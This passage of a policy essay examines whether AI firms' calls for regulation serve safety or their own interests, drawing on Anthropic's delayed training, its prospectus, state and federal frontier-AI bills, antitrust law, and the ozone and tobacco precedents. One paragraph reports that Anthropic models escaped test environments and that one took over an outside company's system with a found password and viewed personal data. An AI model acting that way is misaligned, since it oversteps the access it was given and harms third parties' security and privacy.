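So Anthropic may have given up weeks of its lead while delaying the field as a whole by days. A company that only wanted to slow the race would be unlikely to choose this method, and Clark had argued that a single company's restraint achieves little. Kaplan had used the same argument in February to justify dropping the promise to pause. If Anthropic believed that argument, it either hoped mainly to improve its own security, wanted to set an example, or expected to gain from being seen to delay.

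Anthropic first explained the delay as a security measure. In its prospectus of 26 October, it said it had delayed the training for more than a month to protect its model weights (the trained parameters) and its intellectual property from theft, as NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported. Stolen weights would be dangerous in the wrong hands, but the weights were also an asset that had cost billions, so a company with no fear of extinction might wait a month to protect them. The promise to improve alignment, which Amodei stressed in November, is harder to explain as a way to protect property.

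Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the best case against being impressed. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and outsiders won't know when training starts or be able to check whether the work was ready. Anthropic alone decides what counts as safety research during the 14 days. It had also released new versions of its models on 9 November, so the products it needed to sell that quarter arrived on time. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences.

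### The share offering

Anthropic raised $81 billion in a share offering, and its shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before the essay. Anyone who suspects the warnings are meant to attract investors has to explain what Anthropic told those investors.

Anthropic told prospective investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The State of AI argues that this was a new kind of statement, because talk of extinction had helped Anthropic's image for five years, and now the company was legally liable for what it told people deciding whether to buy. This argument has some merit, but liability also encourages companies to list every danger they can think of, because shareholders can sue if a company leaves out a risk it knew about. An executive who thought extinction was nonsense might still include it on his lawyers' advice.

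In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz was struck by how briefly the filing mentioned existential risk. He thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety so as to look like a normal company. If fear attracted shareholders, Anthropic would have had good reason to emphasize the danger in this filing. It seems to have judged that investors would prefer reassurance, which counts against the theory that the warnings are a sales pitch to them.

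The prospectus also contained news Anthropic had not volunteered before. In faulty cybersecurity tests, four of its models had got into computer systems outside the test environment, during sessions of 10 to 34 hours. One model found a stored password, used it to take over an outside company's system and looked at somebody's personal data. Anthropic had informed those affected and suspended some of its tests. Still, the public learned the details when securities law gave the company a strong reason to disclose them.

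Anthropic told investors that its caution might make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, so any delay to a new model is expensive. Revenue in the third quarter was about $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the quarter before. If growth continued at that rate and depended entirely on new models, a six-week delay would reduce revenue by about 16%, or around $2.6 billion in a quarter of that size. The real loss could be far smaller, since Anthropic may catch up, or larger if customers leave for good.

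The announcement doesn't seem to have frightened investors. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that the shares rose by $14.57, or 15.9%, on the day of the essay. Based on the company's value of about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, that rise was worth roughly $260 billion on paper. The delay shouldn't get credit for all of it, because funds that track the MSCI indexes had to buy the stock at that day's close, and investors had known since October about a delay of more than a month.

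The delay is therefore a weak costly signal. If looking careful raises the share price even slightly, a company this large could recover $2.6 billion many times over. That doesn't mean Anthropic delayed to raise its share price. It made the decision before the listing, when it described the delay to investors as a risk. It presented the delay to the public as leadership only after the listing, but that could be because of the rules on what companies may say during an offering. It had cited those rules when it declined to comment for the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

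The offering also weakened one of company leaders' usual excuses for racing, that shareholders would replace them if they slowed down. Under the arrangements in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company belonging to the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can choose most of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also weigh the interests of the people it affects against those of its stockholders. Ordinary shareholders can't dismiss Amodei for being too careful, though they can sell their shares.

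Money may still push Amodei the other way. Since late 2025, Anthropic has promised to spend at least $417 billion on chips and servers, and it owes much of that whether or not it uses them. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as a plan built on "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. A month later, Amodei asked Congress to limit the speed of that process, which would bind Anthropic's rivals too.

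David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News, in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety. Its leaders will face a harder test in January than they did in November. They will have to decide whether the security and alignment work is good enough to start training, with chips already paid for and Google's new models on sale. If they delay training again, they will receive less praise and lose more ground to competitors.

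## Whether the proposed rules would favour the largest companies

Outsiders can still argue about what Altman and Amodei want, even with OpenAI's private papers and Anthropic's prospectus available. It is easier to work out who would gain from a particular rule, because that depends on whom the rule covers and what compliance costs them.

President Trump responded to the September appeals by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that, "if strongly implemented, will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Stigler might have replied that they rarely do, and that an industry that asks for rules usually expects them to hurt others more than itself.

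### What compliance costs firms of different sizes

Suppose a safety law costs every company it covers $10 million a year in lawyers, tests and paperwork, regardless of the company's size. (The figure is invented, and the laws passed so far probably cost less.) The table shows the share of revenue each of three companies would pay, with and without an exemption for companies that sell less than $500 million a year.

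| Annual revenue | Share paid, no exemption | Share paid, exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% | 0% |
| $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Without the exemption, the law might well put the smallest firm out of business but would barely affect the largest. The exemption spares the smallest firm, but the one with $600 million in sales still pays about 17 times as large a share of its revenue as the largest does. A threshold therefore protects start-ups but leaves mid-sized companies at a disadvantage, and these may be better placed than start-ups to catch up with the leaders.

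A flat fee also gives a growing company a reason to stay small. A company with sales of $499 million pays nothing, but would owe $10 million if it sold slightly more. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it needs about $50 million in extra sales to recover the fee. A charge in proportion to revenue would avoid this. At 0.1%, the $10 billion firm would still pay $10 million, but the $600 million firm would pay only $600,000. Legislators can fund inspectors this way, but they can't reduce the work of testing a model to suit a smaller company, because its model may be just as dangerous.

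Rules can also set the threshold by the computing power used in training. California, New York and Illinois all use 10²⁶ operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of that size takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs roughly $140 million, which few start-ups can afford.

Computing gets cheaper, though. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) warned that a threshold set at today's frontier will eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that costs about $140 million today would cost about $35 million in four years. Ball would rather regulate the company than the model, partly because developers now change their models almost every week.

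Revenue has a different weakness as a measure, because a start-up with $5 billion from investors and no product yet could train a frontier model and still fall below the $500 million threshold. The three states address this by placing lighter duties on any company that passes the computing threshold and heavier ones on those that also pass the revenue threshold.

### Three state laws on one template

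The state laws are so similar that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard. Each requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, report on new models when they release them, and tell the state about serious incidents. The laws define catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

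| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety plans and audits from 2028 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Largest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

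Most AI start-ups build products on models that somebody else trained, so these laws don't apply to them. Under the New York law, companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York also exempts some academic research. These laws therefore don't force the typical start-up to hire a large legal team in order to compete, which is what Andreessen feared.

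The history of SB 53 fits poorly with the theory that the largest companies wanted a barrier to smaller competitors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists Anthropic among the supporters, along with labour, civil society and AI safety groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. Three more business associations, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless legislators amended it. Large technology companies are prominent members of several of these associations.

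Legislators made concessions to the opponents. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which helped companies with revenue between those amounts. They also dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which Anthropic took in about every eight minutes at its August 2026 rate of sales. These two changes lightened the burden on the largest companies.

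New York also weakened its bill. The governor's negotiators cut the RAISE Act's fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Illinois instead made its law stricter by adding audits. That law had sponsors from both parties, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

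SB 53 only requires a company to explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risks, and sets no standard for how well. Complying costs little, so the law can't be much of a barrier to newcomers, but it may not provide much protection either. It also includes a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would help researchers and newcomers who can't afford their own, if the legislature funds it. A company trying to keep newcomers out would be unlikely to ask for such a plan.

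SB 53 probably gave Anthropic at most a small advantage over large rivals with a poorer record of publishing safety reports, because the cost of publishing them is trivial for a company like Google.

### Anthropic's draft and the bills in Congress

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed a framework for federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposal for describing the override of state laws in far more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors that would replace them. If Congress had overridden the state laws first and worked out the replacements later, OpenAI would have been free of the state laws before its new duties began.

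Anthropic's framework was stricter. Amodei wrote that transparency laws and export controls, which Anthropic had supported until then, were no longer enough. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted compulsory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates found it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not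 precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Sacks attacked the same draft for the opposite reason, arguing that its threshold of 10²⁵ operations covered too many companies. That threshold is a tenth of the states', and on the assumptions above, a training run of that size costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford.

The two complaints are compatible, because a self-interested market leader might want duties that it can easily meet and that apply to as many competitors as possible. How much the low threshold would hurt small firms depends on whether it comes with an exemption based on revenue. Weak duties also tend to be cheap to meet, so if the safety advocates were right that the draft was weak, it would have done less to keep competitors out. The stricter laws Amodei asked for on 30 November partly address the advocates' complaint.

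The main bill in Congress has changed too. In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It took its $500 million threshold from the state laws and would have blocked states for three years from regulating the development of models. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that trade associations for the software and information technology industries supported the draft, while Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO union federation objected to the block on state regulation. The legal researcher Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought the block would make it do more harm than good.

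The draft was easier on small developers than the state laws are. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a company needed revenue above $50 million to count as a frontier developer under the draft, whereas the state laws set no minimum revenue for their lighter duties.

Obernolte and Trahan later moved the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill ties a company's audits to its revenue and resources. The July version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*.

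A single federal rule would save companies the expense of complying with several states' rules. Relative to revenue, the savings would help a firm with $600 million in sales more than they would help Google. The largest companies would gain most if the federal rule were weaker than the state rules it replaced. To guard against that, Illinois will accept compliance with a federal standard only if the standard requires audits at least as rigorous as the state's own.

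Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) lists three main proposals before Congress by early December, none of which would override stronger state laws. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties.

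Requiring approval before release is the most likely of these rules to favour incumbents, as in Stigler's airline example, because a regulator who can refuse approval can also delay it. A company with several models on sale can withstand a six-month wait more easily than one whose only product is awaiting approval. Liability, by contrast, costs a developer little until its models hurt somebody, and a company with more customers usually has more chances to do harm. A start-up may have trouble buying insurance, but it is hard to see why a large company would ask for liability as a way to protect itself.

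The companies and their critics agree most on the mildest rules. Representative Sam Liccardo said that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Limits on speed

A law to slow the AI race would affect companies' relative positions even if compliance cost nothing. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on some scale and a rival's scores 80. If the law let each company improve by at most 10% a year, they could reach 110 and 88 after a year, widening the gap from 20 points to 22. A law that instead barred every company from going above 110 would also slow the leader, but the rival could catch up.

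The SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, so its effect on competition would depend on how officials wrote the limit. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for research on better ones, and the effect of that rule would depend on which models it covered. If Congress applied it only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic does with its own 14-day wait, the leader would lose up to three months while its rivals faced no wait. That might be its whole lead, so a leader that only wanted to stay ahead would have little reason to seek such a rule. If every frontier developer had to wait, the gaps between them would stay roughly as they are.

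Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently. Such a ban would hurt the leading AI companies most, because they are the closest to building it and have raised the most money on the expectation that they will.

### Open-weight models

A rule can shut out open-weight models even if it adds no paperwork costs for their developers. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, it can't recall the copies or reliably monitor how people use them. Ball notes that anyone who has the parameters can often remove the safeguards with very little computing power.

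The state laws mostly leave open-weight models alone. California treats publishing an open-weight model as releasing it, so the developer has to issue a report, but the duty to guard a model's parameters covers only unreleased parameters. The rules are less clear for start-ups that adapt other developers' models. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that New York counts the computing used in a model's original training together with that used in any later fine-tuning. A small firm that heavily retrains a very large open-weight model may have to ask a lawyer whether the original developer's computing counts towards its own total.

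Some of the federal bills could be much harder on open-weight developers. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House introduced in July, would require developers of advanced AI to maintain a way to shut down their systems, which might include cutting off users. Anthropic can do that with Claude, but an open-weight developer can do it only for the copies on its own computers. Unless the bill made an exception, it would in effect forbid developers from publishing the weights of any model it covered. Liability for a model's unintended actions would also be especially hard on open-weight developers, because they can't monitor or correct most copies of their models.

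Companies that sell access to closed models would gain from such rules, so the critics' suspicion is easiest to defend here. But a dangerous model cannot be recalled once its weights are public, and that would be a good reason for caution even if nobody made money from closed models. Someone could therefore support the same clause out of concern only for safety or only for Anthropic's profits.

Rules like these might not remove the most important competition, which comes from Chinese developers. The New York law can apply to a company based abroad, but a Chinese developer with no American offices could probably ignore a fine, and American firms that only host its models do not count as frontier developers under the law. American open-weight developers would then have to comply while Chinese ones kept their customers.

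In 2025, Ball thought the benefits of open-weight models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risk, though he expected this could change. A regulator who wanted to keep those benefits could require developers to test each model with its safeguards removed, as an attacker would use it, and forbid publication only if that version proved too dangerous. Such a rule would block dangerous models without also blocking those that merely compete with the largest companies.

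### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Illinois will let each large developer hire its own auditor. The auditor cannot have any financial interest in the developer apart from the fee, and the fee cannot depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The auditor must also have demonstrated competence, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

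These conditions stop a company from paying for a particular verdict, but not from hiring a different auditor the next year. If an audit is worth $5 million a year and the auditor hopes to keep the client for ten years, a harsh first report could lose it $45 million in later fees, and that prospect can influence the auditor even if nobody makes a threat.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have the government license the organisations that assess developers. An assessor that was too lenient could lose its licence, which would give it a reason to be strict even at the risk of losing a client. Anthropic's leaked draft required no licence, so it lacked this safeguard against leniency.

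Ball proposes a market in which government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Developers could choose among these bodies or forgo certification. A certified developer would get protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, where Ball was a fellow. He praised the FRONTIER Act and called for a "competitive market of independent verifiers" in a statement that Capitol Releases published.

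Competition among certifiers keeps prices down, but it might also let developers choose the most lenient one. Ball's plan includes safeguards against that. The plan could still favour large companies, because certification is largely a fixed cost. A large company could buy legal protection for a tiny share of its revenue, while a small developer that couldn't afford certification would remain exposed to lawsuits.

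New York has part of a better arrangement, because large developers must help pay for the state office that oversees them but don't choose who reviews them. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes their contribution as a pro rata assessment. The office will work with a new centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate AI systems and review companies' safety plans. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* puts the centre's backing at $55 million in donations and capital, and the donors' identities will matter for the same reason that the identities of METR's donors do.

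If a regulator assigned evaluators to companies and paid the evaluators from a levy on the companies' revenue, the companies' motives for supporting evaluation would matter much less. An insincere company could not choose a lenient evaluator or drop a harsh one, and a small developer would pay less than a large one. Amodei's voluntary plan lets Anthropic choose its evaluators, so the public has to rely much more on his good faith.

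Government inspectors can also become too close to the companies they inspect. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that this kind of capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know far more than their regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Frontier AI meets all three conditions. An inspector who hopes for a job at Anthropic has a conflict of interest whether the government or Anthropic pays the inspector's salary, so a ban on moving straight from inspecting a company to working for it would help in both cases.

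Publication makes it easier to notice when an inspector serves the interests of the companies it inspects. SB 53 lets a developer black out trade secrets and security details in the documents it must publish, but the developer has to describe and justify what it removed, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. Anthropic was under no such rule when it redacted evidence from METR's report in November. But California keeps confidential the companies' assessments of risks from models they use internally, even though Amodei says automated research inside the companies is one of his main fears.

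### When an agreement to slow down breaks the law

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law since 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Suppose two companies each plan to release a better model in March but agree to wait until September. Neither loses customers to the other, and everyone else goes without the better models for six months. Economically, this is close to an agreement to limit production, which courts treat as one of the worst offences. Executives can go to prison for up to ten years, and customers who sue successfully can recover three times their losses.

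The Justice Department brought a similar case in 1969, accusing the four largest American carmakers of conspiring to hold back devices that reduce pollution. The companies settled. Amodei wants to delay a danger rather than a safety improvement, but good intentions are not a reliable defence. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The court answered that anyone who thinks competition itself is harmful should take the argument to Congress.

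Companies may legally campaign for laws that would hurt their competitors, even together. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that railways had not broken the Sherman Act by campaigning jointly for laws against trucking companies, even though the railways wanted to hurt them. A company may also slow down by itself, so Sacks was right that Anthropic and OpenAI needed no antitrust waiver to stop training their own models. They would need one, or at least some reassurance, to promise each other that they would stop.

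On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Such cases usually take years to reach a judgment on the merits, and this one had not reached one by early December.

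The subscribers will probably find an agreement hard to prove. Four executives' public praise for the same idea doesn't prove that their companies promised each other to act on it, and Google kept releasing new models. But the suit could discourage the companies from making firmer commitments, since a joint timetable enforced by inspectors would be much better evidence of an agreement than a few posts.

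Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Altman said that safety work doesn't need to wait for one. Senators have so far refused to grant the waiver. Most of the competition experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, but they welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies can already use a Justice Department procedure to describe a plan and ask whether the department would object.

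Ball suggests that a third party, either government or a private overseer, pass safety information between developers so they don't have to deal with each other directly. This would work for sharing research on how to stop models from deceiving people. It would help less with a joint slowdown, because companies that agreed to a delay through an intermediary would still have an agreement with each other. A law imposing the delay would avoid that problem, and its terms would be public. A law is also safer than a waiver for anyone who suspects a cartel, because a waiver would let the companies settle the details among themselves.

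### What researchers have found about capture

Much of the public argument assumes that capture means too much regulation. The philosopher Thomas Metcalf develops that worry in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), arguing that AI safety offers powerful organisations enormous potential to enrich themselves unjustly through regulation. According to *analysis in AI & Society*, Longterm Wiki's summary of the paper, the harms that captured rules could do include entrenching incumbents and creating unfair barriers for smaller developers, and Metcalf finds existing proposals for preventing these harms inadequate. His argument gives legislators good reason to design rules carefully, but doesn't show that a particular law is captured.

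People who watch lobbying closely have tended to fear that companies will weaken the rules, rather than use them to keep out competitors. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts from government, academia and civil society in January and February 2024. They define regulatory capture to include both laws that companies have weakened at the public's expense and laws that companies have turned into a barrier to competitors.

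In most of the 17 interviews, the experts' main concern was that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition. One expert thought barriers to entry were irrelevant "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", because the cost of training already keeps newcomers out. Another said that companies weren't seeking such barriers because they had not yet made AI a commercial success. A former congressional staffer thought large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law, which would cost them little and force competitors to match them.

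The point about commercial success is badly out of date, because Anthropic's sales have grown so fast since then. Seventeen interviews are also a small sample, and Wei and colleagues chose the experts partly by convenience and approached nobody who worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. But the staffer's suggestion fits SB 53 fairly well, and later events have supported the experts' main fear. Legislators in both California and New York cut the fines, and California dropped its audits.

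In 15 of the interviews, experts said that industry influences policy by steering which problems policymakers discuss and how they discuss them, and in 13 they mentioned direct advocacy. Wei and colleagues note that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private. Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence they had.

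Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched 100 news articles for signs of capture. They sorted the methods that companies and sympathetic governments use into 27 types, from lobbying to ignoring existing laws, and found 249 instances. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16% of the articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15%.

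None of the 11 recurring justifications was a call for stricter rules to prevent a catastrophe. If companies were mainly using fear to obtain regulation, that argument should have appeared among them. However, most of the articles date from late 2023 to early 2025, before Anthropic began campaigning for binding federal rules.

The total of 249 is less informative than it looks, partly because it depends heavily on which articles were chosen. Researchers picked 25 of the 100 articles because they concerned capture, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the hand-picked articles and 3% of the Reuters ones. The categories are also broad, and include exaggerating what AI can do and breaking copyright law. Two people read each article independently. They initially chose exactly the same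 labels for 21 of the 100, then settled their differences by discussion.

Birhane and colleagues do not claim that these methods changed any law. Showing that would require comparing what companies asked for with what legislators wrote. SB 53 is one of the few cases where part of that record is public. The bill's opponents got audits removed and fines cut. The only frontier developer that supported it got a law that mostly requires companies to publish their own plans.

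## How alliances of believers and beneficiaries work

Anthropic and AI safety groups both supported SB 53, but people can support the same law for very different reasons. In 1983, Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, explained why such alliances often win. He had developed his idea of "bootleggers and Baptists" by watching industries much older than AI. Andreessen later used it to criticize AI companies.

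### Yandle's theory

In 1976, Yandle joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations, hoping to teach regulators some economics. As he recalled in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), many of them already knew quite a bit. He was more surprised that some companies feared he might get rid of the costly rules that applied to them.

His explanation begins with American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the laws because their legal competitors had to shut for the day.

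Each group supplies something a politician needs. The Baptists provide a reason for the law that the politician can repeat in public, and the bootleggers spend part of their expected profits on lobbying and campaigns. The two groups don't have to trust each other or even meet, because they can cooperate "wittingly or unwittingly", in the words of *Author Interview* (2014), a conversation with Yandle's later co-author, Adam Smith. Once the law has passed, the bootleggers don't have to look out for bars that open illegally, because the Baptists do it.

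In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle argued that social regulation lasts when both believers and beneficiaries demand it, because neither moral appeals nor campaign money is enough alone. If he is right, campaigns with both groups should succeed more often than campaigns with only one.

Yandle also expected the details of a law to favour the people who profit from it. A ban on drinking on Sundays would suit the Baptists better than a ban on selling, but bootleggers wouldn't support it because they would lose sales on their best day. His favourite real example is a 1977 change to the Clean Air Act that required new coal-fired power plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did producers of dirty coal in the eastern states, because power companies no longer had much reason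 to buy cleaner coal from the west. Yandle thought that rules requiring a particular technology, or exempting existing products and factories, were clues that such an alliance had shaped a law.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

In 1974 two chemists in California proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make them. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) recounts that the company promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, while it lobbied to delay any rules.

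Environmentalists won the first restrictions on CFCs without DuPont's help. Customers turned against CFC spray cans, and the United States banned most of them. American CFC manufacturers then had too many factories and couldn't raise their prices, while European companies went on selling CFCs for spray cans. DuPont's scientists had found possible substitutes by the late 1970s, but some were toxic and the others cost too much to compete with CFCs, so the company stopped paying for the research.

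British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The next year, two DuPont scientists concluded that growing CFC production would cause serious ozone loss, and senior managers accepted their advice to cap it. The managers also understood that substitutes would probably sell for five to ten times the price of the most common CFCs, that few companies had the skill to make them, and that customers would pay that much only if governments restricted CFCs. DuPont (1986) said publicly that, with the necessary incentives, it could have alternatives on the market in volume in about five years.

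DuPont endorsed international limits that September. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by 2000. Maxwell and Briscoe credit the alarm over the ozone hole and the threat of stricter American rules as well as DuPont's commercial interests. Smith (1998) suggests that governments might not have signed without companies' assurances that substitutes were possible. This fits Yandle's view that profit helps a moral cause succeed, although the spray-can ban had gone ahead against DuPont's wishes.

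DuPont's sincerity is hard to judge. On 4 March 1988 its chairman told senators that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic cuts, according to the critical case study *Du Pont*. A scientific panel then reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and less than three weeks after the chairman's statement the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. A DuPont official testified that nobody had discussed money during the week of the decision. That may be true, but the company had been moving towards substitutes for two years and knew that the panel's report would lead to tighter rules. Its managers may have believed their scientists and also welcomed the profits that following their advice would bring.

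The details did shift towards the version that was more profitable for industry, at least for a while. DuPont planned to replace as much as 40% of CFC demand with HCFCs, related chemicals that also damage the ozone layer, though less. Multinational Monitor (1990) complained that this preserved a multi-billion-dollar market, and quoted an industry group telling Congress that HCFCs could stay in use well into the 21st century. Developing countries wanted to make the substitutes themselves, but failed to get a rule forcing the large companies to license the technology.

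But environmentalists kept working on the details too. In 1990 Congress taxed companies' windfall profits from scarcer CFCs. It also limited HCFCs and set an eventual ban on the most widely used one. Electronics manufacturers switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions, or stopped cleaning them, so DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

The treaty achieved its public goal. By 2018 it had halted 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). Some of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to phase those down. The large chemical companies gained at the expense of small producers, especially in developing countries, though DuPont gained less than it had hoped.

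### Philip Morris and the tobacco law

In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed the power to regulate cigarettes. Philip Morris, the largest American tobacco company, sued along with its competitors, and they won in the Supreme Court in March 2000. By then Philip Morris had begun saying it would accept some regulation, and it soon started to campaign for regulation.

McDaniel and Malone, in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, studied about 3,000 documents that lawsuits had made public. They concluded that the company mainly wanted to repair its image. In one of its polls, telling people that Philip Morris supported FDA regulation cut the share who viewed the company unfavourably from 50% to 35%. The company also thought that regulation was inevitable and that the Republican Congress of 2001 would write a milder law than a later Democratic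 one.

Philip Morris tested explanations for its change of position on focus groups, which found business reasons more believable than moral ones. It then told the public that it wanted stable and predictable rules. A company can admit to one selfish motive to hide another, so such an admission is weak evidence of honesty.

Congress passed the law in June 2009, by 307 votes to 97 in the House and 79 to 17 in the Senate (The Washington Times, 2009). Several leading health charities supported it. The table compares what Philip Morris wanted in 2000 and 2001 with the law's provisions.

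| Subject | What Philip Morris wanted | The 2009 law |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings on packs | Text only, on 25% of the pack | Large picture warnings, front and back |
| Nicotine | No power to remove it entirely | The FDA may reduce it, but not to zero |
| Advertising | Limits only on what children see | FDA limits, and more freedom for states to add their own |

So the company got much less than it had asked for eight years earlier. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, still thought the law gave away too much. It banned strawberry and chocolate flavours but not menthol, and it gave the tobacco industry three non-voting seats on the scientific committee that advises the FDA. Products already on sale in February 2007 did not need the approval that newer ones did, an exemption of the kind Yandle had called a clue. Philip Morris controlled over half the American cigarette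 market, so rules that made it harder to introduce new brands were likely to help it.

*Big Tobacco Could See Big Benefits in FDA Regulations* forecast that the law would raise the industry's profits, because small discount manufacturers would find compliance expensive. A spokesman for Philip Morris's parent company expected more competition instead, as companies developed less harmful products. R.J. Reynolds, a major rival, opposed the bill.

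It is much harder to say whether this law met its public goal. Smoking among American adults fell from about 21% in 2009 to about 11% in the early 2020s, but it had been falling for decades, and taxes, smoking bans and e-cigarettes also contributed. Lawsuits by other tobacco companies kept the picture warnings off packs for more than a decade. The FDA proposed a ban on menthol cigarettes in 2022, but the Trump administration withdrew the proposal in 2025.

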